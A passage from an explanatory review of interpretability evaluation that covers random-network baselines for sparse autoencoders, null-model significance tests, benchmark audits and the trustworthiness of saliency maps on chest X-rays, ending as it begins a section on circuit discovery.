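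Passing a randomisation test shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the tests as necessary but not sufficient, and Yona and Greenfeld suspect that a carefully run version is too weak to distinguish between existing methods. A hospital that knows only that its heatmaps passed can rule out that the method is a pure edge detector, but it can't tell whether a bright patch over the left lung had anything to do with the diagnosis.

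## Sparse features that look meaningful in randomised networks

Researchers can test sparse autoencoders in much the same way as heatmaps. They overwrite a language model's weights with random numbers, train a new autoencoder on the randomised model's activations, and compare its features with those of an autoencoder trained on the original model. If features are concepts that a model has learned, the new autoencoder shouldn't find any, because the randomised model has learned nothing.

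Researchers can directly compare two networks' heatmaps for the same image, but the networks' features don't pair up, so researchers compare how meaningful the features are on average. They can't read every feature to judge this, because a single dictionary may have tens of thousands.

### How a language model grades a feature

The usual measure is an automatic interpretability score. A language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description of what they share. A language model acting as judge then uses the description to predict where the feature is active in new passages, and more accurate predictions give a higher score. EleutherAI, a research group, puts the cost of interpreting 1.5 million features of GPT-2 this way at $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

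The prediction task has several versions. In detection, the judge picks out the passages that activate the feature. In fuzzing, some words in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether those words activate the feature. A common summary of the judge's performance is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that the judge ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

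Suppose a feature fires only on the word "trainers". The description will probably name the word, so the judge only has to look for it, and the score will be close to 1. A feature that fires when writers doubt their own claims is harder to judge, because the judge has to decide whether each sentence expresses doubt and will sometimes get it wrong. The score therefore favours features that are simple functions of the text. The procedure never examines what the network does with the feature.

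### Trained and randomised Pythia models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the comparison on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model, which differ in their layer weights and in their embeddings, the vectors that represent each token as it enters the network.

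| Version | Layer weights | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned weights | Learned |
| Re-randomised throughout | Random, as above | Random, as above |
| Step 0 | The model's own starting values, before any training | Starting values |
| Noise control | Learned | A new random vector each time a token occurs |

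They trained autoencoders on the residual stream, at every layer of the smaller models and every fourth layer of the largest. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the activation vector had dimensions, and could use 32 features at a time. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then described and graded 100 random features from each autoencoder.

In the largest model, the scores of the trained version and the three randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and randomised scores was wider in the smallest model. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations about equally well across these versions. Step 0 differed from the trained model more than the re-randomised versions did, perhaps because its weights are on a different scale.

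Heap and colleagues also tried a tiny dictionary on the 1-billion-parameter model, with two features per dimension and four active at a time. It reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the full-sized dictionaries did, but its interpretability scores were similar. So the score is a poor guide both to the dictionary's quality and to whether the model has learned anything.

The noise control has all the trained layer weights but scores at chance, as expected, because its activations have almost no connection with the words of the text. A network with no learned weights, given ordinary text, scores about as well as a trained one. Together, these results suggest that a high score mainly requires activations from which the words can be recovered. Similarly, guided backpropagation reproduces the image when applied to a random image classifier.

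### Why random networks have readable features

In a random network, every occurrence of "trainers" still starts as the same vector. The residual stream carries that vector forward, so a direction deep in the network still correlates with "trainers", and an autoencoder can find it.

Heap and colleagues give a more general argument. Suppose the vector $x$ that enters a layer is a sparse mixture of concepts, $x = Dz + \text{noise}$, where the columns of $D$ are directions and only a few entries of $z$ are non-zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

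$$Wx = (WD)z + W\,\text{noise}.$$

The directions have changed, but the list $z$ of active concepts is the same and just as sparse. For example, suppose three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). An arbitrary matrix that sends $(a, b)$ to $(2a + b,\, b)$ changes these to (2, 0), (1, 1) and (−3, −1). An autoencoder that could separate the concepts before the multiplication can still separate them afterwards, although nobody trained the matrix.

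Real layers also contain non-linear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network with ReLUs. One dataset was a sparse mixture of 512 features in 256 dimensions, and the other was Gaussian noise with no such structure. Autoencoders compressed the sparse mixture much more easily than the noise, but the difference was much smaller after both had passed through the random network. A random network may therefore create sparse-looking structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models. This matters to an analyst because preserved structure at least reflects the text, while created structure reflects neither the text nor anything the model learned.

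The features themselves do differ between trained and random models. To measure this, Heap and colleagues took the passages that activate a feature most and calculated the share $p_t$ of its activation that falls on each distinct token $t$. The entropy of these shares,

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t,$$

is zero for a feature that fires on a single token, and with logarithms to base 2 it is 2 for a feature that fires equally on four. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, so later features were less tied to particular tokens. In the randomised models it was generally lower and showed no such growth in complexity. Only the trained models had features that were spread over many tokens and still matched their descriptions well. Averaging the scores hides these features among the many easy ones.

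The published examples show a real but modest difference between features from randomised and trained models. One feature from an untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model fires on "trainers" in sentences about tennis coaches, running shoes and medical simulators. A feature from a re-randomised model fires on "Stark" in Starkville, in the name of a lighting company and in Tony Stark. The describing model wrongly labelled this second feature as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. A feature from layer 8 of the trained model has a description about economic development and responds to "Authority" as well as "Development", but "Development" is active in all three of its top examples.

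Anthropic ran a similar control in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights, according to a passage quoted in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion of the paper's first version. The autoencoder found many single-token features, such as one for "span" and one for "nature". Other features fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of them. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would. In that small model, automatic scores did separate trained from random weights, which agrees with the wider gap in the smallest Pythia model.

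Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess-playing transformers in which autoencoders did extract much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that in language, rare words already correspond to meanings, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not appear sparsely in the data. If that is right, a random baseline is most informative when the concept is hard to read off the input. A feature for deception would be a weak finding if it fired on words like "lie" and "trick", because a random network could have such a feature too.

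### Random dictionaries on trained models

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and instead replaced parts of the autoencoder with random values. They wanted to find out how much the standard scores depend on what the autoencoder learns.

Before that, they tested autoencoders on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. They made 100-dimensional activations by adding up random directions from a list of 3,200, with about 20 active at a time. Each autoencoder had the right number of features and the right level of sparsity, advantages that nobody has with a real model. The researchers then checked how close the learned directions came to the true ones. They also measured the explained variance,

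$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mathbb{E}[x]\|^2},$$

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always predicts the average.

TopK, a design that keeps a fixed number of the largest activations for each input, recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features when all were equally common. The other three designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3), yet explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic setting, where some features were thousands of times as common as others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, with about 71% of the variance explained.

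This is largely because some features occur far more often than others. In the distribution Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity. An autoencoder can get most of the way to 71% by finding only those, and training rewards it little for finding the rest. Concepts that matter for safety may well be among the rare features, especially if they relate to behaviour a model seldom shows.

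The experiments on real activations used layers of two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and compared fully trained autoencoders with three restricted versions. In the frozen decoder, the dictionary directions are random and never change. In the frozen encoder, the weights that decide when each feature fires are random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the dictionary. In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions start random and can move as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

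They used two tests besides reconstruction and automatic interpretability. In sparse probing, researchers pick the feature that best separates, say, French passages from others, and measure how accurately it classifies them. Causal editing replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still treat French as the language of Paris. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

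In the headline results, restricted versions scored close to fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But no single restricted version achieved all three scores, as the results for the BatchTopK design on layer 12 of Gemma show.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
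|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder comes close on probing, and the soft-frozen decoder comes close on editing. Even the frozen decoder's directions contain some information about the model, because Korznikov and colleagues drew them from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations.

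The editing scores should also be compared with a baseline of about 0.5, the average for an edit that changed nothing, which would score 0 for changing the target fact and nearly 1 for preserving the others. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is poor by that standard. On layer 19 of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, including the fully trained one, so a near-match there means very little.

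The soft-frozen decoder is a more serious competitor, but its limit is loose. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. A direction $w$ that starts out perpendicular to a real feature $y$ can move to $0.8w + 0.6y$ within the limit. Its cosine similarity with the feature is then 0.6, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that an arbitrary feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any starting direction. But this rules out only a close match, and a partial match may be enough for these tests. Because the soft-frozen decoder can still learn a good deal, it is a weak null model.

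With three training runs per version, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, so the word "match" in the paper's abstract is too strong. Still, an autoencoder with large random parts can get respectable scores, so such scores alone are weak evidence that the dictionary is right. The same was true of TopK on real activations, despite its success on the artificial data.

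### The dead salmon and tests against null models

Both experiments belong to a tradition whose best-known example is a 2009 brain-scanning study of a dead Atlantic salmon. *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, by Bennett, Baird and colleagues, describes how the researchers showed the salmon 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They analysed the scans with a threshold that many researchers used at the time, a probability below 0.001 of a false positive at each point. A cluster of points in the salmon's brain cavity appeared to respond to the photographs, as did a smaller region in its spine.

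A typical scan contains about 130,000 points, so a threshold of 0.001 produces around 130 false positives even when there is no real activity. When Bennett and colleagues applied standard corrections for the number of tests, all the apparent activity disappeared. Every major software package offered these corrections, but 26% of the relevant papers in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 hadn't used them. The study won an Ig Nobel Prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about such corrections.

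Some interpretability findings have the same problem. Suppose an analyst has 100 labelled passages, half of them in French, and searches a dictionary of 73,728 features for the one that sorts them best. If every feature fired at random, the best one would get about 71 right. On 100 new passages it would get about 50, so testing on new examples exposes the error. The overlap between trained and random Pythia models is harder to remove, because a feature that fires on "trainers" will also fire on "trainers" in new text and rightly score well above chance. Comparing that score with chance is a mistake, since features from a random model can beat chance too.

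*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes to compare it with randomised networks instead. The analyst applies the same method to the trained network and to $B$ randomised ones, and computes some measure $T$ of how good each explanation is. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

If a trained network's result is stronger than the results from all 20 randomised networks, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one of the 20 gives a result at least as strong, the p-value is 2/21, or about 0.095, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

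The paper applies this test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations. At every layer of BERT, an older language model, probes could tell positive from negative film reviews much better than chance. But no layer's probe did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 randomised copies, although the later layers showed an upward trend. For identifying parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomised copies.

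A third experiment tested for a "world model", a representation of where places are. Probes on Pythia-160m predicted latitude and longitude from place names. They explained about 45% of the variation from the embeddings alone, before any layer had run. This fell to about 38% after randomised layers and rose slightly after trained ones. By the end of the network the trained model was clearly ahead of the randomised ones, so it had learned some geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

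This test measures what training added, so failing it doesn't mean that the information is missing from the network. A review that contains "awful" is easy to classify from its words, and a random network preserves information about those words. The choice of null model determines which part of training's effect is measured. Keeping the embeddings and randomising the layers, as in the geography experiment, isolates the contribution of the layers. Randomising only one block of layers, or using a half-trained model, would isolate a smaller part of what training added.

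*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that such tests need little compute, often only one pass through a network. This is fair for probes, but testing sparse autoencoders means training a new one for each randomised network. In the study by Korznikov and colleagues, each autoencoder for a model with only 2 billion parameters took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor. At that rate, training twenty would take about ten days.

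The test also suits claims about a whole dictionary better than claims about single features. An analyst who tests 73,728 features at the 5% level should expect about 3,700 false positives if none of the features is real, which is the same multiple-comparisons problem that the salmon study demonstrated. The strictest correction would require about 1.5 million randomised networks, unless the analyst pooled the features of a few networks into one baseline.

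### Replies and repairs

Several people in the online discussion blamed the evaluation method for the Pythia result. One pointed out that single-token features are the easiest to describe, and that all the examples from random networks in the first version of the paper were of this type. Another was willing to bet that features from random networks are much worse. Heap and colleagues largely agree. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones, and they changed the paper's title from *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* to one that faults the metrics.

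This defence is sound but limited. If nine in ten features score well in both a trained model and a random one, a good score is not evidence for or against a feature. Anyone who relied on the score needs other evidence.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) looked for better measures by auditing SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. The automatic interpretability score was highly repeatable, averaging 0.839 over five runs on the same autoencoder with a standard deviation of 0.004, so the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 in the frozen-dictionary experiment is probably real, though small. But a repeatable score may still not track the quality of a dictionary, and Chanin couldn't use artificial data to check whether this one does, because the judge needs real text.

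On artificial data with 16,384 known features, better dictionaries generally got better sparse probing scores, with rank correlations of up to about 0.87. Probing is therefore more informative than the frozen baselines alone suggest. However, almost every trained autoencoder could detect single features with more than 99% accuracy, even though the autoencoders' directions matched the true ones with average similarities of only 0.56 to 0.79. The test is too easy to separate good dictionaries from very good ones. A newer variant that uses 113 datasets instead of 5 was the most reliable measure in the audit.

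Two other measures did badly. Spurious correlation removal tests whether an analyst can delete an unwanted association, such as one between gender and profession, by switching off features. It scored a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. At some settings, scores on this measure and a related one, targeted probe perturbation, got worse the longer the autoencoder trained. Chanin recommends against using either measure.

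Korznikov and colleagues propose their frozen versions as a minimum standard that a new design must clearly beat before anyone credits it with finding real features. Other researchers have tried to improve the features themselves. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a feature stays active when someone paraphrases a passage. In a TopK autoencoder for GPT-2, common features nearly always did. Rare ones stayed active 65% of the time in a small dictionary and 58.5% in a larger one that allowed more active features.

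The loss came mainly from allowing more features to be active at once. When Huang and colleagues raised the limit from 32 to 128, the survival rate of rare features fell by about 15 percentage points, even though reconstruction improved. Rare features often rank barely high enough to be active, so a small change in wording can let a competing feature displace them. A new training objective that keeps features ranked above their closest competitors raised the survival rate by 8.8 points.

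That repair makes rare features more stable, but stability alone doesn't show that the model learned them. Paraphrasing could still be a useful addition to the comparison with random networks. Replacing "trainers" with "running shoes" in a passage should deactivate a feature that responds only to the word "trainers", but not a feature for footwear.

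## How well heatmaps locate disease on chest radiographs

A heatmap that changes when the network's weights change can still highlight the wrong lung. Medical images allow a further check, because a radiologist can outline the disease and researchers can measure how well the heatmap matches the outline, which they call localisation. Most features in a language model can't be checked this way, because nobody can outline where a concept should be.

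### Eight methods and four criteria

In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) tested saliency maps for localisation, sensitivity to the model's weights, repeatability when the same architecture is trained again, and reproducibility across architectures. They used two public collections of chest X-rays, one with 10,675 images for pneumothorax, with the disease outlined, and one with 14,863 images for pneumonia, with boxes around the disease. An Inception v3 network learned to detect each disease from yes-or-no labels.

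Seven of the eight methods were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients with and without smoothing, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM. The eighth, from *XRAI* (2019), divides the image into regions, sums the integrated gradients in each, and builds its map from the regions with the highest totals.

Arun and colleagues scored each map by treating brighter pixels as more likely to be diseased. For the pixels brighter than a given threshold, precision is the share that lie inside the outline, and recall is the share of the outline that they cover. Plotting precision against recall for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it (AUPRC) is 1 for a perfect map.

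In a 100-pixel image, a heatmap might rank the 4 diseased pixels 1st, 2nd, 10th and 40th in brightness. Precision at those ranks is 1, 1, 0.3 and 0.1, so the area under the precision-recall curve is about 0.6. A random map would get about 0.04, the diseased share of the image, so scores for small and large findings aren't comparable. The more common area under the ROC curve would be 0.89, because the many healthy pixels ranked low raise it.

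For pneumothorax, the eight methods scored between 0.024 (smoothed integrated gradients) and 0.224 (XRAI). A U-Net, a segmentation network trained on the outlines, scored 0.404. The U-Net was hardly better than the classifier at deciding whether a patient had a pneumothorax, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.893 against 0.889.

Arun and colleagues also averaged all the outlines from the training and validation images into one map and used that same map for every patient. It scored 0.142, and only XRAI did significantly better. Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from it, and the other four methods did worse. For pneumonia, the average map scored 0.465, and XRAI was again the only heatmap method to beat it, with 0.519. RetinaNet, a detection network, scored 0.596.

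### The best localiser fails the randomisation test

Arun and colleagues tested sensitivity to the weights with the cascade of Adebayo and colleagues, randomizing the network layer by layer until all of it was random. A method passed if the structural similarity (SSIM) between its maps before and after randomization was lower than the average SSIM between its maps of two different X-rays. The table gives the results from the 2020 preprint, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, with the pass mark in brackets. The last column compares how well the trained and random networks' maps located pneumonia.

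| Method | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia | Network with better maps for pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.250 (0.239), fail | 0.173 (0.200), pass | Trained |
| SmoothGrad | 0.565 (0.314), fail | 0.253 (0.315), pass | Random |
| Integrated gradients | 0.306 (0.239), fail | 0.230 (0.212), fail | No difference |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 0.567 (0.501), fail | 0.324 (0.600), pass | Random |
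| Grad-CAM | 0.430 (0.435), pass | 0.369 (0.542), pass | Trained |
| XRAI | 0.814 (0.631), fail | 0.723 (0.646), fail | Trained |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 (0.359), pass | 0.234 (0.299), pass | No difference |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 (0.627), pass | 0.494 (0.564), pass | Trained |

Five methods therefore failed on pneumothorax and two on pneumonia, as the preprint's abstract states. Its main text names only the three methods that passed on both, so readers could think the other five failed on both. Two of the passes on pneumothorax are weak evidence, since Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation exceeded the threshold by only 0.005 and 0.004, with standard deviations of around 0.1. Guided backpropagation also passed only once the cascade had reached the lowest layer, which fits the evidence that it depends mostly on the early filters.

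On both datasets, XRAI located disease best but failed the randomisation test. As with SmoothGrad on the apple leaves, the map that looks best to a reader does not necessarily depend most on the network.

Part of XRAI's failure is probably due to how the test was designed. XRAI takes its regions from the image, so two XRAI maps of the same X-ray share region boundaries even if the networks have nothing in common. The pass mark comes from pairs of different X-rays, which don't share boundaries. XRAI's maps also located both diseases significantly better with the trained network than with the random one, so they depend to some extent on what the network learned.

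SmoothGrad and smoothed integrated gradients both passed the randomisation test on pneumonia, yet their maps located the disease significantly better when they came from the randomised network than from the trained one.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

Arun and colleagues tested repeatability by training a second Inception v3 on the same data and comparing the two networks' maps. To test reproducibility, they compared Inception v3's maps with those of DenseNet-121, a different architecture that detected the diseases about equally well. They set a minimum SSIM of 0.5, the midpoint of the scale, and used pairs of separately trained localisation networks as a higher standard.

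On pneumothorax, two U-Nets agreed almost perfectly, at 0.976, while XRAI reached 0.643 and SmoothGrad 0.176. No method reached 0.5 across architectures. Results on pneumonia were better. XRAI scored 0.754 across architectures and 0.836 between the two Inception networks, slightly above the 0.802 for a pair of RetinaNets.

The randomisation results make these numbers look worse. On pneumothorax, XRAI's maps were more similar to those of a randomised copy of the network (0.814) than to those of a retrained one (0.643). On pneumonia, they were more similar to the retrained network's maps (0.836) than to the randomised copy's (0.723), as they should be.

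Low repeatability doesn't prove that a method is unfaithful. Two equally accurate networks may rely on different evidence, in which case faithful maps should differ. Arun and colleagues accept that explanations need not agree across models. But low repeatability is a practical problem for hospitals. A software update could move the bright patch on a heatmap without changing the diagnosis, and a doctor couldn't tell whether the network now used different evidence. Circuits in language models can be similarly unstable.

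### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists

A segmentation network has an advantage over heatmaps because it learns from outlines that the classifier never receives. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) compared heatmaps with radiologists instead. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding in a test set of 668 chest X-rays from Stanford. Three other radiologists, who also knew which findings were present, outlined them independently. The human benchmark was how closely the second group's outlines matched the first group's.

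Saporta and colleagues used two measures. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover together, so it is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that don't overlap. The hit rate, which is more lenient, is how often the map's brightest pixel falls inside the reference outline. For the radiologists, it uses the single point they chose as most representative of the finding.

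Of the seven methods tested, Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 generally did best. Averaged over the ten findings, its IoU was 24% below the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29% below. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76% for IoU and 66% for hit rate. The classifier detected support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, very well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969, but the heatmap's brightest pixel landed on the device only 36% of the time.

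Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists for two findings, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material). The size of the radiologists' outlines may have contributed. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) found that the second group's outlines typically covered only 68% as much area as the first group's, which lowers the second group's IoU even where they marked the right place. Grad-CAM's hit rate was not significantly higher than the radiologists' for any finding.

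Size and shape explain much of the variation in Grad-CAM's scores. Saporta and colleagues fitted a regression for each of four geometric properties, each scaled from 0 to 1. The predicted IoU was 0.57 higher for the largest findings than for the smallest, 0.43 lower for the most elongated than for the least elongated, and 0.26 lower for the most irregular than for the least irregular.

The evidence about multiple patches of disease is weaker. A visual review with a radiologist found that the maps often merged separate patches into one large area. But in the regressions, the number of patches had no significant effect on the maps' own scores. It did help predict how far their hit rate fell short of the radiologists'.

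Saporta and colleagues suspect that the coarse grid behind a Grad-CAM map causes the poor localization, and arithmetic supports this. If 14 cells span an X-ray 35 cm wide, each cell is 2.5 cm across. A bright patch of two cells by two covers 25 square centimetres, while a round nodule 2 cm in diameter covers about 3. Even a perfectly centred patch would have an IoU of only about 0.13. The same problem affects a long, thin rim of air around a lung, because any patch wide enough to cover it also covers a lot of healthy tissue.

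They also found that IoU was higher when the classifier was more confident, and suggested that heatmaps may be safer to use in those cases. Part of this correlation is an artifact of the analysis, which blanked out the map whenever the predicted probability was below a threshold.

The gap between heatmaps and radiologists remains. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested Grad-CAM on 520 findings from the same benchmark. Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.575 with a DenseNet-121 and 0.381 with a vision transformer, a newer type of network, compared with 0.888 for the radiologists.

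### A replication on arms and hands

*Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues, 2024) applied the four criteria to X-rays of the upper limb, with abnormalities such as fractures, arthritis and metal implants. It tested six methods against boxes drawn by three specialist radiologists. The maps' AUPRC ranged from 0.438 for SmoothGrad to 0.590 for XRAI, while the radiologists averaged 0.816. This comparison may overstate the radiologists' advantage, because they seem to have helped define the consensus used to score them. As with the chest X-rays, no method met all four criteria.

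An earlier conference abstract from the same group, *Can We Trust Saliency Maps to "Explain" Deep Learning Algorithms*, called the localisation "reasonable". It reported areas under the ROC curve from 0.755 to 0.863. Scores in this range are not impressive, because the average map in the chest study scores 0.886 for pneumonia on the same measure.

The randomisation results also changed between the two versions. In the abstract, only the gradient, integrated gradients and smoothed integrated gradients passed. In the published article, every method passed except smoothed integrated gradients. Four of the six verdicts changed, which is a reason not to rely on a single pass or fail.

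### How much of the score comes from position

The average map did well in the chest study because diseases tend to occur in the same places. Qiu measured this effect by moving a heatmap's box to the centre of the image, to a random position, or a fixed distance across it. A method really locates a finding only if its box matches the radiologist's significantly more often than the best of these displaced copies does.

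The test used 984 boxes from ChestX-ray14, the dataset behind CheXNet, covering eight findings. It counted a 10% overlap as a success, which is a lenient criterion. A box in a fixed position could meet it for every enlarged heart, so Qiu excluded that finding. Class activation mapping beat its displaced boxes on two of the other seven findings, and Grad-CAM beat its own on three or four, depending on how Qiu defined overlap. On the outlines from Saporta and colleagues' benchmark, Grad-CAM's average score was slightly lower than its displaced boxes' score under one of the two definitions of overlap.

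Radiologists passed the same test on four to seven of the seven or eight usable findings, so it is possible to pass. A high average can hide a lot of variation. In Chapagai and colleagues' study, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.964 for an enlarged heart at the hospital that supplied the training data, but 0.053 for pleural thickening at two hospitals in Hanoi.

### Whether localisation is the right yardstick

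Saliency maps were designed to show what a classifier relies on, not to outline disease. If the classifier relies on something other than the disease, a faithful map should miss the disease. Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. A classifier could detect many cases from the tube alone. A map that correctly highlighted the tube would get a poor score, because much of the tube lies outside the outlined pneumothorax.

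A poor localisation score therefore doesn't show whether the classifier or the map is bad. The same ambiguity led Sundararajan and colleagues to rely on axioms. Saporta and colleagues add that a misleading map could cause people to reject a sound classifier.

A study of brain scans shows that this concern is realistic. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify three types of tumour. For pituitary tumours, accuracy was about 95%, but the brightest pixel of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the tumour only 7% of the time. Earlier research had shown that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from parts of the scan outside the tumour, so the maps may correctly show what the networks relied on, or they may be inaccurate.

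The objection is valid as a point about faithfulness, but it doesn't justify using heatmaps to locate disease. Several companies sell chest X-ray software that uses such methods to show doctors where the disease is, and a map that misses the disease has failed at that purpose, whatever the reason. Arun and colleagues recommend using a network trained for localisation instead, which is sensible if the doctor only wants the location.

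Neither a low nor a high localisation score shows whether a map is faithful to the classifier. Qiu built a map that does not use the classifier, so it cannot explain the classifier's output. The method uses a network trained without disease labels to compare each patch of an X-ray with the same position in 1,000 other X-rays, and highlights whatever looks unusual. By the 10% criterion, this map still located 54% of the 984 boxes, compared with 53% for class activation mapping and 57% for Grad-CAM.

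Multiplying this map by the class activation map raised the figure to 64%. Qiu then tested faithfulness by covering patches of the image, as Selvaraju and colleagues had, and calculated the rank correlation between the resulting changes in score and each map. The correlation was 0.22 for class activation mapping, 0.20 for Grad-CAM and 0.15 for the combined map, so the map that localised best was the least faithful. Its advantage in localisation also depended on the rule used to turn the map into a box. Under two other rules, it localised less accurately than both standard methods.

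Akter and colleagues also found that a higher hit rate did not bring a consistent improvement in faithfulness. They added a training penalty that encouraged Grad-CAM maps to stay consistent when an image was flipped or cropped, and the hit rate across all three tumour types rose from 27% to 36%. Three tests of faithfulness gave mixed results. Restoring the brightest pixels first to a blank image recovered the prediction somewhat faster than before, which is better, but deleting them first from the original image reduced the prediction more slowly, which is worse. A test that removed whole regions gave the same score with and without the penalty.

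Such tests come closer to measuring faithfulness than localisation does, but *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) warns that their results depend on the size of the patches, what replaces them, and whether the researcher tracks the predicted class or the correct one. Covering part of an X-ray also makes the image unnatural, as blurring does.

Researchers still treat a sensible location as proof of sound reasoning. *Explainable Two-Stage Xception-Swin Transformer Learning for Body-Part-Aware Fracture Detection in Musculoskeletal X-Rays* reports that three kinds of heatmap agreed on anatomically meaningful regions, and concludes that its network had learned real signs of fracture instead of shortcuts. One of the three methods covers parts of the image and measures how the network's output changes, so the agreement is some evidence that those regions matter. It doesn't show which features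 within a region matter, and a network could rely on a plaster cast, which is in the same place as the fracture.

A plausible location is also a poor guide to whether a particular diagnosis is correct. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map was concentrated on the chest and tested whether this separated correct positive findings from false alarms. For the DenseNet, the area under the ROC curve was 0.484 at the original hospital and 0.487 at Stanford, no better than guessing. It rose to 0.618 in Hanoi, but the classifier's own confidence did better there, at 0.685. Their Grad-CAM maps had passed the randomisation test, since the maps from before and after randomising the output layer had a correlation of only 0.03.

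Chapagai and colleagues explain this with a property of class activation maps. In a network like DenseNet-121, adding up the map $M_c$ over all $H \times W$ positions gives

$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = HW\,(z_c - b_c),$$

where $z_c$ is the class score and $b_c$ a constant. The map spreads out the same evidence that produced the score, so it can't serve as an independent check on it. A confident false alarm needs strong evidence from somewhere, and that evidence is usually in the chest too.

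Localisation can measure faithfulness if researchers first establish which region the model depends on. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) does this for models that answer questions about X-rays in words, using a benchmark of regions confirmed to causally influence the answer. Existing attribution methods often failed to find those regions. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tests overlap and causal influence separately. Every medical vision-language model it examined failed at least one test, while ordinary chest X-ray classifiers passed them all. The classifiers' heatmaps therefore contain some information about what the network uses, although the correlations of about 0.2 in Qiu's study suggest it is limited.

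## Why two analysts can find different circuits in the same model

In the chest X-ray studies, heatmaps changed when researchers retrained the network. The circuit an analyst finds can change even when the network stays the same, because it also depends on the analyst's choices. If a developer offers a circuit as evidence about a model, an auditor who makes other reasonable choices may find a different circuit in that model.

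### The choices in a circuit search

Wang and colleagues found their 26-head circuit largely by hand, but software can now do the search. It treats the network as a graph whose edges carry the output of one component to another. GPT-2 small has 32,491 such edges. The usual approach is to score every edge by activation patching and keep the edges that matter most:

$$S(e) = Y(x;\; e \leftarrow x') - Y(x)$$

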